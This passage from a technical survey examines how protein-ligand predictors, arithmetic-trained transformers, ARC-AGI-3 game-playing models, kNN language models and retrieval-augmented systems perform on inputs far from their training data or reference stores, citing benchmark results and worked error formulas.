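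Several checks support the result for Nesso-1. The most common group contains only seven families, but leaving out any one of them changed the gap by at most 0.015. About three quarters of the items in that group have a protein that also appears elsewhere in the collection with another ligand. When Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues kept only proteins that appear once, the gap was 0.49, so exact repeats of a protein do not explain it. On the 2,147 items with predictions from both models, the gap was 0.48 larger for Nesso-1 than for ligand-kNN (95% interval 0.25 to 0.72).

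### Why the flat kNN curve is misleading

The researchers had removed the test protein's whole family from the data available to ligand-kNN, so its store held no example from that family, whether the family had one structure or several hundred. There was therefore little reason to expect its accuracy to rise with family size, and the comparison does not show that kNN is robust to distance and learned models are not.

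Nesso-1 had no such restriction. Its training data are undisclosed but may well have included many proteins from the common families. The comparison therefore doesn't meet the condition that both systems should have the same examples. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues used ligand-kNN and the random forest, which were both restricted, to check whether common families are simply easier to predict, not to test kNN. The flat curves suggest that common families are not easier, at least for models that rely mainly on the ligand.

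A simpler program in the same study looks up the training examples from the query's protein family and returns their average binding strength. With a random split, its predictions had a correlation of 0.564 with the true values, not far below the 0.588 that Nesso-1 achieved over all families. When the researchers held out whole families, the program had nothing to look up and returned the same number for every query. This makes the correlation undefined, but the researchers report it as zero.

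The random forest, which used both the protein and the ligand, fell from 0.740 to 0.456 under the same change. It clearly kept more of its accuracy than the lookup program, but the lookup program represents retrieval poorly because it ignores the ligand. A second forest that used only the ligand fell from 0.676 to 0.503, so similar ligands still carry useful information when the protein family is new. A fairer test, which MIRAGE does not include, would run one kNN model that uses both the protein and the ligand, with and without the query's family in the store.

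Family size also changed which model was best. Over all families and the full range of binding strengths, Nesso-1 had the highest correlation at 0.588, followed by the random forest at 0.479 and ligand-kNN at 0.407. For families with at most five structures, the random forest was highest at 0.411, followed by ligand-kNN at 0.350 and Nesso-1 at 0.324. The 95% interval for the random forest's lead over Nesso-1 in these small families, 0.007 to 0.167, barely excludes zero. Ligand-kNN did not differ significantly from either model.

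Another test used a single viral enzyme for which only two related structures were public before 2023. Across 643 compounds, Nesso-1 ranked binding strength with a Spearman correlation of 0.486, compared with 0.469 for ranking by molecular weight alone and 0.395 for Boltz-2. One enzyme is weak evidence about others, but this result is consistent with the low correlations for rare families.

Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues caution that the number of public structures is only a stand-in for what a model trained on, and that rare families may be harder for other reasons.

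### Supplying related sequences

In the same study, the researchers changed the information a model receives without changing the model. Boltz-2 can use an alignment of related protein sequences, which a search program collects from large databases at the time of the query. They ran Boltz-2 with and without this alignment on 50 proteins from families with one structure and 50 from families with at least 301. A prediction succeeded if it placed the ligand within about 2 ångströms of its true position. They also tested three docking programs, which start from the protein's true shape.

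| Program | Given the protein's shape | Success, rare families | Success, common families |
|---|---|---|---|
| smina | Yes | 62% | 86% |
| SigmaDock | Yes | 52% | 80% |
| DiffDock-L | Yes | 18% | 54% |
| Boltz-2 without related sequences | No | 2% | 66% |
| Boltz-2 with related sequences | No | 46% | 66% |

Giving Boltz-2 the related sequences raised its success rate on rare families from 2% to 46%. This turned 22 failures into successes and caused no new failures. The rate on common families did not change. Much of the loss on rare families therefore came from missing information that a search could supply.

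The search is a form of retrieval, so in this case retrieval made a learned model more robust. It worked because a protein can be far from everything in one store but close to many items in another. Laboratories may have determined few structures in its family, while the much larger sequence databases contain hundreds of its relatives.

Related sequences did not help in every case. With them, another model, Chai-1, improved from 22% to 33% on rare families but fell from 58% to 46% on common ones, and many of its runs failed. The sequences helped Boltz-2 place the ligand, but even with them, its predictions of how strongly the ligand binds were useless for rare families.

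Learned docking models can differ greatly in how much worse they do on rare protein families. Smina, which scores positions with a fixed formula and did not learn from these families during the experiment, also did worse on the rare ones, so some of those targets were probably harder to begin with. Of the two neural networks, SigmaDock's success rate fell only slightly more than smina's, while DiffDock-L's fell by two thirds. With 50 proteins in each group, only the larger differences are reliable.

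### Structures unlike any in training

Runs N' Poses, the public test that Škrinjar and colleagues built from newly released structures, measures distance more directly. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* that the test counts a training structure as similar only if it has a similar ligand in a similar position in a similar pocket of the protein, so sequence similarity alone is not enough.

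Recent models still perform poorly at the low-similarity end of this scale. *Co-Folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) tested four of them on 90 ligands with similarity scores below 20 out of 100. AlphaFold3 placed 28.9% of the ligands correctly, ESMFold2 27.8%, Protenix 21.1% and OpenDDE 15.6%. Sampling error alone is about ±9 percentage points for AlphaFold3, so the order of the first three is uncertain. On a general set of 526 protein–ligand pairs, the same models succeeded on 55% to 64%.

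Jang and colleagues also combined the internal representations of all four models before generating a structure. This raised the weaker models' success on the 90 ligands, but no combination did better than AlphaFold3 alone. The models may share much of the same weakness because they learn largely from the same public structures.

A success rate of 29% is low, but probably much higher than copying would achieve. By the test's definition, no training structure in this group has a similar ligand in a similar position and pocket, so a program that copied the ligand's position from its nearest example should nearly always fail, though Jang and colleagues did not test one. For structures close to the training data, Škrinjar and colleagues had found that copying worked almost as well as AlphaFold3. Together, the two results suggest that a learned model's advantage over copying is larger for structures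 far from the training data, even though the model performs much worse on them.

Similarity to the training data only partly predicts whether a model will place a ligand correctly. Across seven models, Broster and colleagues found that the similarity score separated correct from incorrect predictions with an average AUROC of 0.771. In one case with a similarity of only 4.6%, every model placed the ligand correctly in all 25 attempts. In another with a similarity of 90.2%, four of six models failed every time. Broster and colleagues suggest that the models may use patterns in the training data that the similarity score does not capture. If so, some structures classed as far from the training data are closer to it, in ways that affect the models' predictions, than their scores imply.

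### Do learned models degrade more gently?

The expectation is best supported when the learned model is compared with systems that can only copy stored answers. In the question-answering tests, those systems scored zero on questions with new answers, while the learned model got some right.

A learned model's advantage is much less dependable against retrieval-based systems that average or adapt the examples they retrieve. Kernel regression and kNN lost the same share of their accuracy on larger clusters, and retrieval-based tabular models recovered some of their lost performance once their stores included recent rows. Nesso-1, which retrieves no stored examples, lost most of its correlation on rare families. There is no theoretical reason to expect either approach to win in general, since a fitted rule helps beyond the data only if it remains true there.

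How steeply a model's performance declines seems to depend more on the information it uses than on whether it stores examples. The lookup program relied entirely on the protein family, so it had no information to use when the family was missing. The random forest also used the ligand, and it kept more than half of its correlation. Boltz-2 placed ligands far better in rare families when it had related sequences.

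The point where two systems' curves cross is more useful for choosing between them than the slope of either curve. In MIRAGE, Nesso-1 falls behind the random forest somewhere between families with 6 to 20 structures and those with 2 to 5. A laboratory studying a protein with fifty known relatives should therefore prefer Nesso-1, despite its steeper decline, but one studying a protein with only two or three would probably do better with the forest.

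## Testing whether a model applies a rule or leans on nearby examples

Nesso-1 keeps no reference store, yet its predictions were nearly useless for protein families with few known structures. A learned model can still depend on particular training examples, because its parameters can store them. A large enough network can fit each example separately and interpolate between them, much as kNN does, without representing the rule that produced the answers.

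Suppose the bank has always approved firms whose debts are below half their turnover. A network trained on the 500 files might have learned that rule, or only that firms with certain figures usually get a loan. It would approve a typical bakery in either case, so the developer can't find out which it learned by testing it on firms similar to those in the training data. The developer can instead remove the files of firms that resemble the bakery, retrain the network on the rest and test it on the bakery again.

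*Case-Based or Rule-Based* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as generalising from a rule if its accuracy stays about the same when it is trained without the nearby examples, and from examples if its accuracy drops. The paper calls reliance on examples "case-based reasoning", although the model doesn't search a store of cases. The definition applies only if the remaining data still contain everything needed to learn the rule. If the bank removed every firm with high debts, for example, no network could learn where the limit lies.

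### A hole in the addition table

Hu and colleagues' leave-square-out test applies this definition to arithmetic. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, to add two numbers from 0 to 99. The 10,000 possible sums form a grid, with one number on each axis. The researchers removed a square of 441 sums in which both numbers were from 40 to 60, trained the model on the rest and tested it on the square. Every number still appeared in training, but those from 40 to 60 were only added to numbers outside that range. For comparison, they trained another copy on a random 70% of the sums and tested it on the others.

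The model trained on the random split reached 100% accuracy. The copy trained without the square did well near the square's edges but failed towards the middle. Too little data can't explain these failures, because this copy trained on about 9,560 sums and the successful one on only 7,000. Accuracy also dropped on four other tasks, including addition in base 9 and word problems about chickens and rabbits.

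The size of the square determines how far its middle is from the training data. In a square with sides of 10, the central sum is 6 steps from the nearest training sum, and GPT-2 answered everything correctly. With sides of 20, the distance is 11 steps, and the hole appeared. Accuracy fell further with sides of 30 and 40.

Hu and colleagues then trained GPT-2 to write out each sum digit by digit before answering. This greatly improved accuracy on the larger squares, and the hole shrank to triangles. The model could add 42 and 43 but not 47 and 48, where the tens column requires 4 + 4 + 1. No training sum contained that step, because every pair of numbers in the forties lay inside the square. Someone who understands carrying would add the 1 anyway. But this version of the test nearly breaks its own condition, because it removed one of the steps the model had to learn the method from.

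The test also compares two separately trained networks, one trained on all the examples and one trained with some removed. Earlier work cited by Hu and colleagues found that small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) can learn a real algorithm for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. When Hu and colleagues repeated that training with some sums removed, test accuracy stayed well below training accuracy. A network might therefore find a rule only when its examples cover the whole range. In that case, the removal test would suggest that the network trained on all the sums relies on examples, even if it applies a rule.

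### Reciting the rule

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues gave the model the rule. Each training input contained a short Python program for column addition, and each training answer showed the program's steps, with the line being applied and the updated digits and carry. After fine-tuning on 100 sums of one- to five-digit numbers, GPT-3.5-turbo added 12-digit numbers with over 95% accuracy. Llama-2-7B, a weaker model trained on about 500,000 examples, reached 91.1% on nine-digit numbers, compared with less than 40% when its training answers showed digit-by-digit working without the program.

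These models had learned to follow a rule given in the input, which is easier than discovering one. GPT-3.5-turbo also got 46.2% of 15-digit sums right when it answered directly, so it probably knew a good deal about addition before it saw the 100 examples. Most of the remaining errors were slips, such as deleting two digits from a list instead of one.

The experiments are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that by July 2026 its GPT-5.6 Sol model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. The hole in GPT-2's addition table is not evidence that such a model adds by relying on nearby sums. The method is still useful to anyone who controls a model's training data.

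### Puzzles built to be unfamiliar

Outsiders can't run a removal test on most leading models because they can't see the training data or retrain the model. They can instead write tasks unlike anything the model is likely to have seen, as the ARC-AGI benchmarks do. In the first two versions, a model is given a few pairs of coloured grids. It must infer how the first grid in each pair turns into the second, then apply the same change to a new grid.

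*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains why keeping test puzzles private does not guarantee that they are novel. A developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. If the training data included millions of such puzzles, few test puzzles would be far from it. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of the benchmark, whether or not the developers intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned the benchmark's colour code.

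ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come with no instructions. The model has to work out what its actions do and how to win. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. The designers considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both with less than half the code of two separate solutions. The 25 public games are easier than the 110 private ones and share few mechanics with them, so practising on the public set should help little. At least two of ten people had to finish each game without having seen it before.

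The score rewards models that learn a game in few moves:

level score = (smaller of 1.15 and human actions / model actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that never finishes scores 0%. Later levels carry more weight than earlier ones.

At launch, the best model scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, gives two scores for that model, 62.7% and 99.9%. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% in November, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

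Each pair of scores comes from one model run with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets long. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to the harness. But as ARC Prize describes it, the second harness gives the model a better memory of its own reasoning and no advice on how to play.

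Advice on how to play carries over much less well. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. (Constantin reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics within days, so the 96% may have changed.) Copying from similar games doesn't explain such efficient play well, unless the training data included games much like these private ones.

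The models may have been trained on similar games. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before its first move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning considers this consistent with training on that genre of game. The result covers only one model on a few games, and the models that scored close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 are newer than Opus 5.

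Smaller models have a large gap between their scores on the static puzzles and on the games. The table gives percentages from ARC Prize's results page for October and November 2026.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.09 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.81 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
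| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0 | 61.3 | 2.82 |

Dense training on static puzzles would produce this pattern, but so would the games being harder. A model that infers the rules correctly but slowly also scores badly, because the scoring formula squares its inefficiency. The strongest models can clearly work out rules that no public example contains. The distance between the private games and the models' training data is unknown, so the benchmark doesn't show how the models' error changes with distance.

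### Rules and examples in the input

When a query is far from the stored examples, it matters whether the model extracts a rule from the retrieved examples in its input or just compares the query with them.

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a model applies a rule or compares examples, using items with two features. Suppose a red circle and a red square are both called "dax", a blue square is called "wug", and the model must name a blue circle. The simplest rule uses colour alone and gives "wug". A model that compares examples by overall similarity should choose each name about half the time, because the blue circle is as close to the red circle as to the blue square.

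The researchers first trained small transformers from scratch, using lists of random numbers as the features. When a model learned the labels during training, and so stored them in its weights, it always followed the rule. They trained another model on sequences whose labels changed every time, so it had to read the labels from its input. Given the three combinations in its input, this model chose the two labels equally often, as expected if it were only comparing examples.

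A pretrained language model with 70 billion parameters, by contrast, partly followed a rule. Chan and colleagues gave it colour and shape words with nonsense labels in the input. The model already favoured colour, so they measured how much more often it used a feature when that feature predicted the label. This increase appeared for both colour and shape. The effect was weaker with 7 billion parameters and almost absent with 1 billion.

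Training data may explain the difference. The small transformers did not start using rules from the input when they were made bigger, but they did when they were trained on sequences that required a rule. Chan and colleagues suggest that ordinary language contains many rule-like patterns, which only larger models pick up. If so, current models should rely on rules even more, but the experiment can't confirm that.

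The small transformers' rule-based use of their weights is compatible with GPT-2's failure on the missing region of its addition table, because the second test is harder. In Chan and colleagues' test, the model only has to ignore one feature of a new item, and it has seen both of the item's features before. GPT-2 had to compute sums across a whole missing region. Since a model can pass the easier test and fail the harder one, a developer should name the test when reporting whether a model applies a rule.

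### The same facts in the weights or in the input

A developer who wants a language model to use new documents can fine-tune it on them or place them in its input. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods using Gemini 1.5 Flash and made-up facts that the model could not already know. To test the second method, the researchers put the whole training set in the input, or a random eighth of it for the largest sets.

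One dataset describes fictional celebrities. For those in the test, the training text gives the name before the description, as in a sentence stating that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The test gives the description and asks which of four names fits. The model was right almost every time with the dataset in its input but almost never after fine-tuning, although guessing would be right 25% of the time. The fine-tuned model kept choosing other celebrities' names, which had followed descriptions in training.

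The model had the fact in its weights but could use it in only one direction. Distance would probably not have predicted this failure, because the reversed question shares nearly all its words with the training sentence and most embeddings would place the two close together.

Placing the material in the input had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning in other tests. One used 100 comparisons between nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and tested the model on the reverse. Another used 69 simple syllogisms. Fine-tuning beat chance on these, but placing them in the input worked much better. The richest dataset had 2,200 short articles about 110 categories, with real relationships under made-up names. Fine-tuning produced some correct reversals here, perhaps because other facts in the articles supported the same conclusion. When training gave only a category's parent,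 so the model had to infer everything else about the category, placing the articles in the input hardly helped.

Fine-tuning worked much better after Lampinen and colleagues expanded the training data. They had a language model read the documents and write out what followed from them, including reversals and conclusions that combined several documents, and added these statements to the training set. In many cases, the fine-tuned model did better than the original model with the documents in its input. The main experiments used a single model that is now old, and the researchers did not test reasoning models.

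### Retrieving what training left unused

The follow-up, *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), examines whether retrieval can repair such failures. Latent learning means picking up information that is useless for the current task but may help with a later one. The term comes from experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze, then went straight to the food or water once they needed it.

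In the clearest test, researchers trained transformers from scratch on 4,096 codebooks, each translating 40 symbols into code. The training documents included full definitions of the codebooks and examples of encoded messages. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a message. The models could recite these definitions, and they could encode the unused symbols when the definition was in their input. When it wasn't in their input, they scored close to zero on those symbols.

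Another version of the model used an "oracle" that always placed at least one relevant training document in the input, along with some irrelevant ones. This model encoded the unused symbols very well. The oracle also fixed the model's failures on reversed relations. In that test, the researchers trained the model on 20,000 statements and 19,800 of their reversals, then asked it for the missing 200 reversals. Retrieving only irrelevant documents gave no substantial improvement, so the benefit came from the documents' content rather than the longer input.

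Retrieval helped less with longer tasks. In simulated mazes with 20 objects, an agent trained on routes to 15 of them and then had to find the other five, which it had often passed. Retrieving past episodes from the same maze significantly improved its success at finding these five, but it still did far worse than on the familiar targets.

The model also had to learn how to use what it retrieved. Some training documents contained both a relation and its reversal, or both a codebook's definition and a message in that code. When Lampinen and colleagues left these documents out, accuracy with the oracle was only about 12% on the held-out reversals and 6% on the unused symbols. A developer who adds a search tool to a model that hasn't been trained on such documents may see little benefit, even if the search is perfect.

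Real searches are not perfect, and Lampinen and colleagues state that they deliberately set this problem aside. If a search finds the right item for a share h of queries, then:

accuracy = h × accuracy with the item + (1 − h) × accuracy without it

A system might answer 90% of queries correctly when it has the right item and 5% when it doesn't. It would then score 90% with an oracle that always supplies the right item, but 56% with a search that finds it 60% of the time. The search is likely to succeed less often for queries that look unlike the documents they depend on. Expanding the training data avoids the search, but the developer then has to guess which questions people will ask.

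## Testing language models that retrieve text

A language model that retrieves text can use both the stored text and its own parameters to answer a query. When a query is far from the stored examples, the parameters may still hold the answer, but irrelevant retrieved text can lead the model to answer incorrectly when it would have been right without retrieval. How often this happens depends partly on how the system combines the two sources.

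### Mixing two predictions

A kNN-LM combines them at every word. If x is the text so far and y a possible next word, Khandelwal and colleagues define the probability of y as:

p(y | x) = λ × p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) × p_LM(y | x)

Here p_LM is the ordinary language model's probability and p_kNN comes from the retrieved neighbours. Each neighbour adds a weight of e^(−distance) to the word that followed it in the stored text, and the system rescales the weights to add up to 1. The developer chooses λ by trying several values on held-out text. Khandelwal and colleagues got the best results with 0.25 when the store held the model's own training text, and with 0.65 when a model trained on Wikipedia used a store of books to predict books.

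Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, give figures that show how neighbours can do harm. One of their test passages describes honey bees that moved less as they became more "intoxicated". Where this was the right next word, GPT-2 XL gave it an average probability of 0.518, but the neighbours gave it only 0.137. In the bee passage, the two nearest neighbours continued with "in" and "with". With λ = 0.25, the mixture is:

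0.25 × 0.137 + 0.75 × 0.518 ≈ 0.42

If none of the neighbours had continued with "intoxicated", p_kNN would have been zero and the result 0.39, the lowest possible value, because the formula always keeps 75% of the language model's probability. But the neighbours can still make a wrong word the top prediction by adding to its probability.

### Swapping the store

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested what happens when the store and the text come from different fields. They used one store of about 610 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia, news and reviews, and another of 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. The models are now outdated, but a developer can easily repeat the test with newer ones. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better.

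| Model and store | Wikipedia text | Mathematics text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B alone | 10.63 | 7.90 |
| Llama-2-7B, Wikipedia store | 9.74 | 8.75 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics store | 11.33 | 7.23 |
| Llama-3-8B alone | 9.70 | 5.36 |
| Llama-3-8B, Wikipedia store | 9.32 | 6.03 |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics store | 10.37 | 5.22 |

The matching store always helped, and the wrong store was always worse than no store. The wrong store did harm because the votes in the formula always add up to 1, so neighbours that are all far away get the same total weight, λ, as neighbours that are all close. A smaller λ would have reduced the damage, but a fixed λ cannot suit both text that matches the store and text that doesn't.

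On Wikipedia text, the matching store lowered perplexity by 8% for Llama-2-7B but only 4% for Llama-3-8B, the better model. The wrong store raised perplexity by about 7% for both.

Lower perplexity did not reliably lead to better answers. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 14.83% to 12.05% with the Wikipedia store and to 13.48% with the textbooks. Even a store that matched the subject matter did not help much with harder questions. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, yet the Wikipedia store slightly lowered the scores of all three models that Geng and colleagues tested. Stores helped more with simpler tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive.

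### The right answer among the neighbours

These failures could come from the search missing the right text or from the way the system uses what it finds. To separate the two, Geng and colleagues built stores from the question sets, including the test questions and their answers, so the right answer was always among the neighbours. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 25% to 50%.

Perfect retrieval removed about a third of the errors. On the remaining half of the questions, the system had the answer but did not give it. Perplexity fell from 158 to 8 in the same test, which would have made the improvement look far greater.

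A kNN-LM failed to use its neighbours on a question that lists three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets and asks for the number of instruments. The language model alone correctly answered 11, but the kNN-LM answered 10. The neighbours were sentences that also led up to a number, such as the time needed to complete a route. Another question asks which actor from the series *Stargate SG-1* also appeared in an episode of *Twin Peaks*. The neighbours concerned only *Stargate*, and the system named the wrong cast member.

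A kNN-LM cannot use its neighbours to count the instruments or cross-check the two casts, because it only adds up their votes for the next word. RAG lets the model read and combine several passages, but it can also fail at packing, the step that fits the retrieved passages into the model's input. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts packing failures separately from retrieval and generation failures. It also reports cases where the search covered more of the needed text but the answers got worse.

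### Rare words

Khandelwal and colleagues believed that a store of examples helps most with rare patterns, such as names and facts, because it records them explicitly while a model's parameters may not. They based this on selected cases in which the nearest stored examples predicted the next word much better than the language model did, so these cases cannot show how often the stored examples do worse.

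Nishida and colleagues tested the belief on a whole test set built from documents with many rare phrases. The kNN-LM still lowered perplexity, from 17.30 to 15.68. But for words that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the store of 117 million tokens, the neighbours gave the right word a lower average probability than the language model did, and the difference was largest for words with fewer than 1,000 occurrences. The improvement came from common words. For "song", which occurred 67,141 times, the neighbours' average probability was 0.525, compared with 0.421 for the language model.

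When a word occurred fewer than ten times in the store, it was usually missing from all 1,024 neighbours that the search retrieved. The stored contexts of rare words are scattered among those of other words, and the compression used to keep the store manageable distorts them more than it distorts other words' contexts. A rare word can therefore effectively be in a coverage gap even though the store contains it.

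### Rare facts

RAG's search is easier than a kNN-LM's because it usually uses a whole question, which often names the rare person or place, while a kNN-LM has to find the right context for every next word. A language model tends to learn a fact only if its training data repeat it often, but RAG can use a fact that appears in just one stored passage if the search finds it. RAG should therefore help most with rare facts, if the store covers them.

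In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) tested models on about 14,000 questions about subjects of varying popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters answered 15% correctly and the much larger GPT-3 answered 19%. A model with 2.7 billion parameters and a retrieved passage did better than GPT-3 on these questions. For the most popular subjects, retrieval made little difference or reduced accuracy.

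More recent models know many more facts, but the pattern remains. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) tested GPT-5 Mini on four collections of documents and found that retrieval helped most on the documents the model knew least about.

| Documents | Correct without retrieval | Correct with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 74% | 81% |
| Company reports | 42% | 56% |
| US law | 26% | 46% |
| Patents | 25% | 58% |

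### Answers repaired and spoiled

Retrieval can improve a model's answers on average while making many of them worse. Mallen and colleagues compared GPT-3's answers with and without one retrieved passage, and checked whether the passage contained the right answer.

| GPT-3 alone | GPT-3 with a passage | Share of questions | Passage contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 24% | 83% |
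| Wrong | Right | 17% | 88% |
| Right | Wrong | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval raised accuracy from 34% to 41%. It corrected 17% of all answers but changed another 10% from right to wrong. The retrieved passage contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval corrected the answer, but in only 14% of the cases where it introduced an error.

Multiplying the last two columns gives GPT-3's accuracy after a good and a bad search. When the passage contained the answer, GPT-3 was right 84% of the time, compared with 51% on the same questions without a passage. When the passage did not contain the answer, accuracy was about 10%, about half the 22% it achieved without a passage.

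*Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) proposes a simple condition for when retrieval is worthwhile:

P_ret × P_gen > P_param

P_ret is the probability that the search finds the right passage, P_gen is the probability that the model then answers correctly, and P_param is the probability that it answers correctly without searching. For GPT-3, P_ret × P_gen is 0.42 × 0.84 ≈ 0.35, barely above the P_param of 0.34. The real gain was larger because the condition excludes correct answers after a failed search, which made up another 6% of all questions.

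*Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 11 newer models, 1,500 questions, and between 5 and 100 Wikipedia passages per question. It measured how often an answer with retrieval was at least as good as the answer without it. All the models scored above 80%, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Mistral-Large did worse with retrieval on about 14% of the questions, enough to make it less accurate overall than without retrieval.

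This measure favors weak models because a question that a model gets wrong without retrieval can't lower its score. A model that got every question wrong without retrieval would score 100%. Cao and colleagues say some larger models scored lower than smaller ones because they had more right answers that retrieval could turn wrong.

When retrieval turns a model's correct answers into wrong ones, the share of its correct answers lost is more informative than the share of all questions affected. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly without retrieval, and retrieval makes it answer 14% of all questions wrongly that it had answered correctly, it has lost nearly a quarter of its correct answers. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) reports the share of correct answers lost on scientific questions that take several steps to answer. The two worst results were 14.1% for an early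 version of Mistral Large and 11.7% for Llama 3.3 70B.

### Far from the store, or far from the training data

A question can be far from the stored documents, far from the model's training data, or both. Suppose a bank gives its staff a language model that searches the bank's policy documents. Those documents include the bank's lending limit for bakeries, which isn't in the training data. The training data probably includes the year euro notes came into use, which the documents don't mention. Both cover the meaning of "collateral", and neither includes a rival bank's unpublished lending limit.

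| Store covers the question | Training covers the question | Benefit of retrieval | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Small | A wrong or outdated passage overrides the model |
| Yes | No | Large | The model misreads the passage |
| No | Yes | None | The model abandons a right answer |
| No | No | A sign that information is missing | The model invents an answer |

A developer can sort test questions into these four groups by asking the model each question without retrieval, to find out whether training covers it, and by checking whether the search returns all the passages that the answer requires.

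Cho and Lee sorted GPT-5 Mini's results by whether the model answered correctly without retrieval and whether the search found everything needed. When the model failed without retrieval but the search was complete, it answered 71% of the patent questions correctly and 82% to 83% of those on company reports and US law. When the model could answer without retrieval but the search was incomplete, it kept only about half of its correct answers on these three specialist collections and 9.6% on Wikipedia. Cho and Lee attribute this loss to the model relying on incomplete passages over its own knowledge, so that it declined to answer too often. When the model failed without retrieval and the search was incomplete, it still answered 24.9% of the company report questions correctly, because its own knowledge and the retrieved passages could each supply part of the answer.

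All these questions came from documents in the store, so the missing passages were search failures rather than gaps in the store's coverage. In both cases, the model's input lacks the text it needs, but adding documents helps only with a coverage gap.

The search failed mainly where documents were very alike. One of the best search models found every needed passage among its top ten results for 89% of the Wikipedia questions, 63% of the patent questions, 47% of the company report questions and 41% of the US law questions. The average similarity between documents rose in the same order. Questions that required several facts were much harder. For company reports, the share fell from 90.1% for questions that required one fact to 8.5% for those that required four, as misleading near-duplicate passages crowded out the others.

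### When the model knows the answer and the passages do not help

The developer's instructions can determine whether a model uses its own knowledge. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on 37 questions about well-known subjects. When the model had no passages and was told to use its own knowledge, it was right 83.7% of the time. Fasolino then gave it three true but irrelevant passages and told it to answer only from them or reply that it lacked information. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs.

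Even properly retrieved passages lowered accuracy to 77.6%. The model could state without retrieval that the American footballer Colin Kaepernick had played for the San Francisco 49ers, but when the search missed that fact, it replied that it had too little information. An instruction to answer only from the passages makes sense for the bank's lending limits, where the model would otherwise guess, but it also prevents correct answers to general questions.

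Uninformative passages do less harm when the instructions leave the model free to use its own knowledge. In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on 700 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They wrote a reference article for each question, then made faulty versions. Replacing the content with filler on the same topic did much less damage than replacing the right answer with a plausible wrong one. When given articles with wrong answers, the models missed between 25% and 72% of the questions they had answered correctly with the correct articles.

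The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, depended most on the store. It scored 42.3% without retrieval, 98.6% with correct articles and 27% with wrong ones, where guessing would give 25%. The 98.6% is unrealistic for RAG because each article came from a test question and stated its answer. The more informative comparison, between kinds of faulty article, suggests that a store with no relevant passage is usually safer than one with a passage that looks right but is wrong. Yang and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy without retrieval did not predict how accurate it would remain when given faulty articles.

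### When neither source has the answer

If neither the store nor the training data covers a question, the model should say that it does not know. Older models seldom did. Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, collected questions for which none of the top five passages contained the answer and told the models to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. On Natural Questions, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered 96% of these questions wrongly. GPT-4o mini answered 54% wrongly, replied "unanswerable" to 44%, and answered 2% correctly from its own knowledge.

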